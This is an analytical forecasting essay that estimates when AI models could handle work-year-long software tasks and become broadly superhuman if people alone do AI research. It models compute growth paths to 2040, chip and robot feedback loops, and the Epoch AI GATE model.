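If people did all the research, the best models would probably become able to do software tasks that take a person a full work-year sometime between 2029 and 2035. The date depends on how long compute keeps growing at its recent pace and on how much each increase improves capability. Estimates quickly become less certain for later years. By 2040, models could do tasks that would take a person anywhere from nine years to tens of thousands of years of work, though nobody could set a real task at the upper end of that range.

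### A model of compute slowdowns

The closest published forecast of the human-only path is by Whitfill and colleagues, from November 2025. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and the algorithmic part of effective compute depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments.

The main version leaves out researchers. It assumes that compute is the only scarce input to research, so adding more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. This assumption rules out an automated research loop. The human-only path also rules one out, but it does so by excluding AI researchers, who might well speed up progress if they were allowed.

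If compute grows steadily for long enough, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing in proportion to it. Suppose also that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. Then

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in R&D compute

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

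Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take an r of about 0.95 for OpenAI from earlier work. Multiplying γ by 1 + r gives 0.89, so horizon should grow nearly as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record well, since its R&D compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

The forecast works only if γ stays constant as models grow. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute alone. If γ is constant, horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families.

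A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906) across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The trend levelled off at the high end, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which wastes some of the largest model's compute. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The same slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

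This tests only half the model. It supports a steady link between compute and horizon, but it doesn't show whether research slows when compute growth slows. The historical record can't show this either, because compute and horizon both grew steadily throughout. None of the Llama or Qwen models is a reasoning model, and the researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They predict that models will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend would suggest. They expect 80% reliability on these tasks to come seven years later than the trend would suggest. This delay is longer because models are further from 80% reliability, so more of the remaining progress has to happen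 after the slowdown begins.

Including human researchers in the calculation makes little difference. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as it has at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing γ to fall as compute grows matters much more. A curve of this kind fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (0.972) and lengthens the delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

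### The rule by hand

If compute growth fell from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the middle case for chip output in the 2030s, compute would take 3.4 times as long to double (ln 4 / ln 1.5 = 1.39 / 0.41). A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 24 months.

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Those doublings would take under four years at the old rate and over 12 at the new one. If the baseline is instead a doubling every four months, they would take about two years without a slowdown and about seven with one.

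The rule exaggerates the delay, because it assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues think the lag is only months while compute is growing fast. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate, partly because companies would learn to make better use of what they had. The simple research model used earlier to project algorithmic progress gives about two years. The commenter also expects that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

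### The model's first year

OpenAI's projection follows the old trend until 2028, so for 2026 it predicts that time horizons double every seven months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Fifteen months of growth at that rate would have brought the best models to about 10 hours, but they reached 27 hours.

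Other trend-based forecasts were also too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 forecast of what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 and found that he had underestimated progress.

Faster compute growth can't explain the error. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 requires compute to grow nearly 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that world chip sales have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Something must have changed how much horizon a given amount of compute yields.

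AI's help with research came too late to account for most of the change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 (about 4.4 months) in the first eight months of 2025. The 135-day figure predates the agents that now do research. The further drop from 4.4 months to 3.6 is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. AI probably caused some of that, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as meaningfully accelerating the company's research. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

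Another possibility is that developers moved compute into research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a year earlier. If they are right, the additional compute went to experiments and customers. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, that should have slowed progress, because horizons grow about half as fast when only experiments grow as when training runs grow too. The shift can explain the acceleration only if experiments are much more valuable than the model assumes.

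METR also revised its set of tasks. When forecasters at the AI Futures Project switched to the new set in early 2026, they shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Their reasons included the faster trend on the new tasks and strong results from new models (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). So the revision accounts for some of the apparent acceleration.

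Errors in how METR times people seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

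The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This unevenness made progress look faster than it was between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025, at about an hour. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

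RL fits the timing best, because developers scaled it up in 2024 and 2025, when the doubling time fell. If RL is the main cause, the faster growth could continue on the human-only path, but only while RL keeps adding as much capability for each increase in compute.

The error in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the central claim that slower compute growth would slow progress. The forecast's weak point is its assumption that γ is fixed, because γ seems to have risen by nearly half in about two years. If training compute grew 4-fold a year and algorithms improved 6-fold, effective compute grew 24-fold. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 8-fold a year, which gives a γ of about 0.65.

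### Three paths to 2040

The three paths below start at the end of 2026 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the size of Grok 4's), a horizon of 27 hours, and algorithms that people improve 3.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress then slows as the number of researchers and their compute grow more slowly, as in the earlier research model. Because γ is so uncertain, each path has one horizon for a γ of 0.45 and another for 0.65. No path includes a new breakthrough or a penalty for the shortage of text.

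On the **trend path**, the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year until the end of 2030. Chip output probably grows 2.2-fold a year, so the largest run's share of the world's AI computing has to rise about elevenfold, close to the one-time tenfold increase available in 2025. After 2030, chip sales grow 1.5-fold a year. The stock of installed chips grows a little faster than that at first. Training runs grow in line with the stock, 12-fold from 2030 to 2035 and another 8-fold by 2040. Until 2030, the number of researchers grows 1.3-fold a year and their compute 2.2-fold. After that, the yearly rates are 1.1-fold and 1.5-fold.

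The **chip-limited path** is the same until the end of 2028. After that, chip production falls behind demand, and developers cannot take a larger share of it. Compute for training runs and for R&D then grows 1.4-fold a year, and the number of researchers grows 1.1-fold. *Slowdown After 2028* also arrives at 1.4-fold, but because of limited funding. Once funding stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as the amount each dollar buys. A commenter on that post gets 1.56-fold by multiplying 1.3-fold growth in chip production by 1.2-fold growth in performance.

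On the **collapse path**, AI spending halves in 2027 from about $730 billion and never recovers. The largest training run still grows fourfold that year, because idle chips are cheap to rent, and then grows 1.4-fold a year. Even constant spending makes the installed stock of compute grow about that fast if computing gets 30% cheaper every year. The number of researchers stays constant until 2030 and then grows 1.1-fold a year. R&D compute grows 1.4-fold a year from the start.

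For example, on the trend path training compute grows 256-fold by the end of 2030 and algorithms improve 150-fold, so effective compute grows about 38,000-fold. Raising 38,000 to the power 0.45 gives about 115, and multiplying that by 27 hours gives a horizon of about 3,100 hours. The table gives horizons in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, so this is 1.6 work-years.

| Path | End of | Largest run (FLOP) | Effective compute (2026 = 1) | Horizon if γ = 0.45 | Horizon if γ = 0.65 |
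|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2030 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 38,000 | 1.6 years | 13 years |
| Trend | 2035 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 37 million | 34 years | 1,100 years |
| Trend | 2040 | 1.2 × 10^31 | 7.6 billion | 380 years | 36,000 years |
| Chip-limited | 2030 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 2,900 | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| Chip-limited | 2035 | 8 × 10^28 | 470,000 | 5 years | 66 years |
| Chip-limited | 2040 | 5 × 10^29 | 41 million | 36 years | 1,200 years |
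| Collapse | 2030 | 5 × 10^27 | 300 | 2 months | 7 months |
| Collapse | 2035 | 3 × 10^28 | 28,000 | 1.3 years | 10 years |
| Collapse | 2040 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 2.1 million | 9 years | 170 years |

The paths differ less in when models reach a given horizon than in the horizon they reach by a given year. Models can do tasks of one work-year in 2029 or 2030 on the trend path, between late 2029 and mid-2032 on the chip-limited path, and between late 2031 and early 2035 on the collapse path. Even the collapse path takes less time than the 12 years in the hand calculation, which started from the old seven-month doubling time and assumed that algorithmic progress would slow immediately.

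A slowdown has little effect on milestones that are already close. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment for the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence. They allowed for slower growth in compute and labour, but not for AI's help with research. The start of their window moved from late 2027 to mid-2028 and the end from mid-2029 to mid-2030, a delay of about a year at most.

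### The assumption that matters most

γ has the largest effect of any single number. On the chip-limited path, raising it from 0.45 to 0.65 multiplies the 2035 horizon by 14, from 5 years to 66. That is more than the difference between the chip-limited path and the trend path at a γ of 0.45, which is a factor of 7.

The other assumptions affect the same result much less. If compute grows 1.56-fold a year after 2028 instead of 1.4-fold, the 2035 horizon roughly doubles. An error of 2.3 times in the starting horizon makes every later figure wrong by the same factor. If developers have to spend half their training compute on writing synthetic text, the horizon falls by about a third.

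Fitting the model to the recent trend makes the forecast less sensitive to the past rate of algorithmic progress than relying on the Llama and Qwen measurements does. If that rate was threefold a year instead of sixfold, the chip-limited horizon in 2035 drops from 5 years to just over one at a γ of 0.45. But slower algorithmic progress also means that effective compute grew less during 2024 and 2025, so each increase must have lengthened the horizon more than it seemed to. Matching the four-month doubling then requires a γ of 0.84, which gives a 2035 horizon of 53 years, not far from the original 66.

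A γ of 0.65 is probably the better guide for the next two or three years, since horizon growth has not yet slowed. For the 2030s, a γ nearer 0.45 seems more likely. By then RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute, and in the Llama and Qwen data γ already seems to fall as models get bigger. The strongest reason to expect γ to rise instead is that long tasks may not be much harder than medium ones for a system that can notice and correct its own mistakes. In that case, the horizon would grow faster and faster as effective compute increases. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement on this point, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

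### What very long horizons mean

A horizon of 34 years is an extrapolation with no measurements to check it against. To measure a horizon, METR has to know how long tasks take people, and it can't pay someone to spend decades on one. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was using then. The newer tasks extend the range but are still far shorter than a work-year.

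It is also hard to say what a 34-year task would be. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task. A good example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. Few projects that take decades are so hard to split. A large piece of software may take hundreds of work-years, but a team builds it in parts, and each programmer's part takes much less time. A model with a horizon of a few years might therefore be able to do nearly everything that a model with a 1,000-year horizon could.

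Forecasters who use horizons have trouble with this too. Lifland and colleagues think it unclear what finite horizon, if any, would mean that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo had guessed three years at 80% reliability, but he cut his guess to one year in early 2026, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. If 80% horizons stay about a tenth as long as 50% horizons, as they were for Opus 4.6, the trend path gives 80% horizons of two months to a little over a year in 2030. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

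METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times came from people new to the problem, who are slower than someone who already knows the project. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours in real research, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. For 80% success, Naam's ratios imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

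If models' time horizon on real research stays nine times shorter than on METR's tasks, the delay depends on how fast horizons grow. On the trend path before 2030, models would be able to do real research tasks of a given length one to two years after they could do METR's tasks of that length. On the chip-limited path in the mid-2030s, the delay would be about four to five years. The ninefold gap could widen, since Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend during 2026. Models are also getting better at work that depends on judgement, but from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

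ECI gives less extreme figures, because it rises by a roughly constant amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a constant factor. If the past 24-fold yearly growth in effective compute corresponds to 15 ECI points a year, the trend path adds about 50 points by 2030, 82 by 2035 and 107 by 2040, and the collapse path adds about 27, 48 and 69. Extending the recent ECI trend in a straight line would add 60 to 72 points by 2030. The trend path adds fewer because human researchers would improve algorithms 3.5-fold a year instead of sixfold. Even the collapse path's 27 points by 2030 exceed the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

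## Could AI speed up its own growth without doing AI research?

AI could make computing power grow faster without doing any AI research, but probably not by much before the mid-2030s. It can earn money that pays for chips, raise economic output, and help build factories and power plants. In the middle case for the 2030s, chip output grows 1.5-fold a year, and these effects might raise that to about 1.6-fold. The increase would be far larger if robots could do most physical work.

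### Software, chips and factories

Forethought separates three ways in which AI could improve AI. In software feedback, AI finds better training methods and data. In chip-technology feedback, AI does the design and research now done by people at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In chip-production feedback, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table adds investment, where AI provides the money and people do the rest. The delays are based on how long training runs, chip projects and construction usually take.

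| Feedback | Typical delay | Allowed on the human-only path? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | No |
| Chip technology | One to three years | Only with the AI tools of 2025 |
| Chip production | Two to four years | Yes |
| Investment | One to five years | Yes |

Better software improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design improves only new chips. If sales grow 1.5-fold a year, one year's sales make up about a third of all chips sold so far. A design that is 30% better therefore adds only about 10% to total computing power in its first year.

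Forethought rates each loop by how many times output doubles when inputs double, so a value above one means acceleration. It cites an estimate of about 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, it suggests roughly 4, which it has already reduced because researchers use up the easiest improvements first. It lowers this by a further, unspecified amount because chipmakers may be nearing physical limits, but still expects a value comfortably above one. It gives no value for chip production but considers this loop the most likely to accelerate by itself, at about 80%, compared with 65% for chip technology.

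An accelerating loop can still be slow. Forethought gives the example of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. The estimate for chip production also assumes that robots do all the physical work. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so growth continues at a steady rate. Growth accelerates if the robots also improve robot technology. On the human-only path, AI could redesign a robot's joints but not the model that controls it, so this loop would be weaker than Forethought assumes.

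### Why chip design is a borderline case

Designing a chip resembles AI research because both involve proposing ideas, testing them and deciding what to try next. But a better chip doesn't change training methods, and a law against self-improving AI might not cover it. Much of the work is also routine engineering that software has long helped with. Downing reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell AI agents for chip design, but that older tools still check the agents' work.

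OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom and says they went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years. However, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring. OpenAI also says AI explored possible implementations, shortened testing and improved the arithmetic circuits, but Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI.

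Shan and colleagues say the work began in mid-2024, which puts tape-out around autumn 2025. The human-only path allows any AI tools that contributed to the design by then.

Newer tools may do more. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), written from an investor's point of view, reports that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. That would help the industry, where about 53% of companies struggle to hire engineers who know the advanced design software. But a shorter cycle mostly gives a one-time gain. If designs improve 1.3-fold a year, saving a year makes each new chip 1.3 times better than it would have been, and after that chips improve at the old rate. To raise that rate, AI would have to do research, because it would need to keep finding better designs than people would.

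### Revenue and the wider economy

OpenAI's Jalapeño announcement describes the revenue loop, in which more efficient computing allows better models, which become better products, whose revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. This loop still works on the human-only path, but more weakly, because models improve more slowly.

Forecasts of computing growth already include most of the effect of AI revenue on chip purchases. AI spending grew quickly in 2026 partly because revenue did, and the trend path assumes that buyers can pay for all the chips the factories make. Adding revenue feedback to these forecasts would count most of it twice. Extra revenue would matter more after a collapse in investment, when money rather than factory capacity would limit chip purchases.

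In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil doubts that better models bring in much more money per chip. He calculated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. The figure probably rose in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in eight months, while the world's stock of AI chips probably less than doubled. However, the two companies may also have used a larger share of those chips.

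AI could also fund more chips indirectly, by making the whole economy richer. So far its most visible effect on output is the construction boom, which has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But that boom is spending on AI, and the feedback loop would only work if AI raised output in the rest of the economy. If AI lifted world growth from 3% to 6% a year for ten years, the economy would end up a third larger than otherwise. The same share of it would then buy about a third more computing, which is a small addition in a decade when yearly chip output grows 58-fold.

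### The GATE model

The most detailed model of these loops is Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025). Its three linked parts calculate how much effective compute an investment buys, how many tasks that compute automates, and how much the economy then produces and reinvests.

More compute automates no new tasks until it reaches some threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the tasks left at the threshold, until AI can do them all. If the threshold were 10^30 FLOP and full automation took 10^35, each tenfold increase would automate another fifth of those tasks.

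*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, also makes rapid expansion expensive, because new chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and need specialised equipment. The cost of adding computing power is

cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where x is the new computing power as a share of the existing stock, and a and χ set how quickly costs rise. With a at 1 and χ at 3, expanding the stock by half costs about 1.6 times the normal price, and doubling it costs 2.3 times.

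Even so, Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that, according to the model, the best level of investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 34 times what the world is spending on AI in 2026. The figure is so high because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, which makes earlier full automation very valuable. The model's standard settings also give economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* could hardly believe it.

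In Potlogea and Ho's model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The tasks that still need people hold output back, but less than they expected. With their standard setting, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's effective labour at most 2.5-fold, if the displaced workers moved to the other tasks. At 70% of tasks, the limit is about 21-fold. When they added cautious investors, workers who cannot change jobs and developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

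Critics think the model makes important errors, some of which overstate growth and some of which understate it. Golub, an economist who reviewed it, objects that it holds the relationship between human and AI labour fixed, although better AI might go from assisting experts to replacing them. Greenblatt thinks the model effectively ignores superhuman performance, including AI that changes how fast people can build chip plants. Epoch AI admits that the model lets AI replace people in every task without robots, which physical work would need. The model also leaves out the supply of training data.

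Another problem for the human-only path is that the model treats research as something money buys, whether people or AI do it, so an investment boom speeds up software progress without anyone having to find more human researchers. The paper suggests weakening the link between investment and software progress for anyone who thinks people are the bottleneck. Epoch AI says the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative lessons and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. The model is good evidence that AI could justify far more investment, but it is a poor guide to how soon factories could turn that money into chips.

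### Broad automation or slow factories?

Erdil thinks the feedback loops through the physical economy will matter more than automated software research. In his view, researchers need more computing power for experiments and more data from the real world, and a data centre full of simulated researchers cannot supply either. An economy in which AI does most of the work could supply both, because it would build more of everything, including chips. He sees only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power.

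But Erdil does not expect this to speed up AI soon, because he expects no substantial acceleration in the economy or in algorithms until AI has automated much of the economy. Events at Anthropic in 2026 count against his prediction about algorithms, if METR is right that AI has already sped up the company's progress considerably. They provide little evidence about the physical loops, which have barely begun.

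Those loops could eventually be very fast. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI does the thinking and directs human workers. This could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Making workers more productive and moving people into manual jobs could each double output, and running organisations better could triple it, which multiplies to 12 before rounding down. After that, robot factories could double their number about once a year.

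AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates yearly doubling, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. If machines do all the work, no output has to go to wages, so the economy can put much more of it into new machines. The interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* says the estimate holds even under heavy regulation. But these forecasts assume AI that can already do all cognitive work, so they describe what could follow broadly superhuman AI better than what could help produce it.

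The case for a slow response is that building things takes time. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and over two years in most Western countries. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply of precision gears currently limits output to about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

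Robots made in 2030 could then help build factories for ASML and its suppliers. Construction would take perhaps two years, and chipmakers would need another year or two to install the extra machines and make chips with them. The first large effect on computing would come around 2034, or 2037 if capable robots arrived three years later.

Extra labour may not help chipmakers much. Building a Tesla Gigafactory takes about 2,000 people, and a rich chipmaker can hire that many, but specialised machines are harder to get. Denain and Rivière note that chips need clean rooms and precision measured in nanometres, while gears need only micrometre precision and no clean rooms. AI might help sooner with power, because much of the wait for a US grid connection is spent processing requests, though local residents and regulators would still have to agree.

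Past cases suggest that urgent demand can speed up production a lot. In those Denain and Rivière find most comparable, such as tanks in the Second World War, it multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The lower figure would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 1.15-fold to 1.6-fold a year. There are 700 EUV machines in use, so ASML would have to deliver over 400 more in the first year, about four times what it hopes to make in 2028. Wartime governments could convert car factories to make tanks, but nobody has spare factories that can make EUV machines.

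### The effect on compute growth

A reasonable guess is that, starting in 2033, the permitted loops raise growth in leading-edge capacity from 1.15-fold to 1.25-fold a year. ASML could achieve that by expanding its output about 30% a year for a decade, with AI and robots helping its suppliers keep up. The table compares this with two stronger cases. In the third row, AI also improves chip designs starting in 2030, raising yearly gains in computing power per area of silicon from 1.30-fold to 1.35-fold. In the last row, capacity doubles every year starting in 2035.

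| Case | Yearly growth in chip output once the loops take effect | Output in 2040 (middle case = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra feedback | 1.5 | 1 |
| Investment and construction | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus AI chip design | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Full physical automation | 2.6 | 16 |

In the second row, factories reach the middle case's 2040 output a little over a year early. If training runs grew as much as chip output and algorithms improved in proportion, effective compute in 2040 would be about three times larger and time horizons roughly twice as long, which is about one year of progress on the trend path. Allowing AI to design chips as well brings chip output forward by less than another year, so whether a law permits this matters much less than whether it stops AI from improving software.

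The last row would matter for the human-only path only if capable robots came well before broadly superhuman AI. That is possible, since installing pipes and assembling machines doesn't require brilliance at science. People would still have to develop the models that control the robots and find enough data on physical work to train them.

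## Would the resulting systems be broadly superhuman?

Compute scaling and human researchers alone would probably produce broadly superhuman systems in the 2030s if compute keeps growing as forecast. If investment collapses, it could take until the early 2040s. Systems able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive several years earlier, perhaps between 2028 and 2034. The main doubt is whether progress on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to work that needs judgement and to skills people learn on the job.

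### The case for yes

Models are already better than experts at some things. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a machine-checked version of its generalised form, along with AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Results like these are better evidence than benchmark scores because the answers could not have been in the training data.

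Capability has also risen steadily with effective compute. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, up from about 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its scores in mathematics (170) and software (164) differ by six points, which is less than half a year of progress at the baseline rate.

Finally, the human-only path adds enough effective compute for 69 more ECI points by 2040 on the collapse path and 107 on the trend path, which is four to seven times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress in mathematics has continued past the level of human experts, and nothing in the record suggests that progress in other fields stops there.

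The argument is weak where it moves from these gains to superhuman ability at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. ECI averages over many benchmarks, but whether a system is broadly superhuman depends on its weakest fields. A model could gain 100 ECI points and still negotiate worse than a good diplomat. Steady progress therefore makes superhuman ability very likely in fields with good benchmarks, but it remains uncertain in other fields.

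### Forecasts without AI's help

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance of broadly superhuman AI before 2028. Several of the methods behind this forecast assume no further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) and got July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much faster they work gave mid-2028.

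The group's full model, which does include feedback, gives February 2027, only five to seven months earlier than the research-taste method. Part of that difference comes from a higher estimate of how good models' taste already is. The early dates therefore depend mostly on the current pace of progress, but that pace already includes AI's help, which the group thinks makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

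The forecasts can be redone without that help. At 29 ECI points a year, a forecast of mid-2028 implies that models at the end of 2026 are about 44 points short of the target. At the baseline rate of 15 to 18 points a year, human researchers would need about two and a half to three years to close that gap.

| Method | Original forecast | Points still needed at the end of 2026 | Forecast at 15 to 18 points a year |
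|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July to September 2027 | 16 to 21 | Late 2027 to spring 2028 |
| Share of research automated | Late 2027 | About 28 | Second half of 2028 |
| Employees' reported speed-up | Mid-2028 | About 44 | Mid- to late 2029 |

This assumes that research ability rises in step with ECI. Lifland and colleagues describe a simpler forecast from August that gives a similar delay. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that at a 20-fold speed-up a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The extra speed would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to go from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to between 8 and 10 months at the end of 2026, the date would be between spring and autumn 2029. This forecast covers only programming, so replacing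 researchers would take longer.

Even people who use the same model disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. Their forecasts also change quickly. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

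The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their most likely year but earlier than their median. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to 75%. The dates in the table may therefore also be too early.

### From AI research to everything else

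Broadly superhuman AI is a higher standard than AI that can replace researchers. In a run of the AI Futures Project's model where the feedback loop falls just short of an explosion, the two are about two years' worth of progress apart. At the baseline rate, that is roughly 35 ECI points, so broadly superhuman AI would need to score 51 to 79 points higher than the models of late 2026.

The next table applies these thresholds to the three paths to 2040. Progress is slower than in the previous table because the paths allow for slower growth in compute, the number of researchers and algorithmic efficiency.

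| Path | Able to replace the best AI researchers | Broadly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 |
| Chip-limited | 2028–2032 | 2033–2039 |
| Collapse | 2028–2034 | 2036 to early 2040s |

The second column of dates is much less certain than the first, because the distance between the two standards comes from a single model run, and the people who built that model expect faster progress than most. If judgement and practical skill improve more slowly than benchmark scores, the distance in ECI points is larger than in that run.

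### Estimates based on the brain

Before there were trends like these to extend, forecasters tried to estimate directly how much compute transformative AI would require. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report from 2020. The low end of her range was 10^24 operations, which is what a brain has done by age 30, after about a billion seconds, if it does around 10^15 a second, as it may. The high end, 10^41, was an estimate of all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fell in between. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

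Cotra's range spans 17 powers of ten, so it rules out very little. The low end, the figure for a human upbringing, turned out to be too low. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times that figure, and GPT-4 was far from matching an adult at most work. The high end is ten billion times the largest run on the trend path in 2040, but Cotra counted operations using 2020 methods, and better algorithms would close much of that gap.

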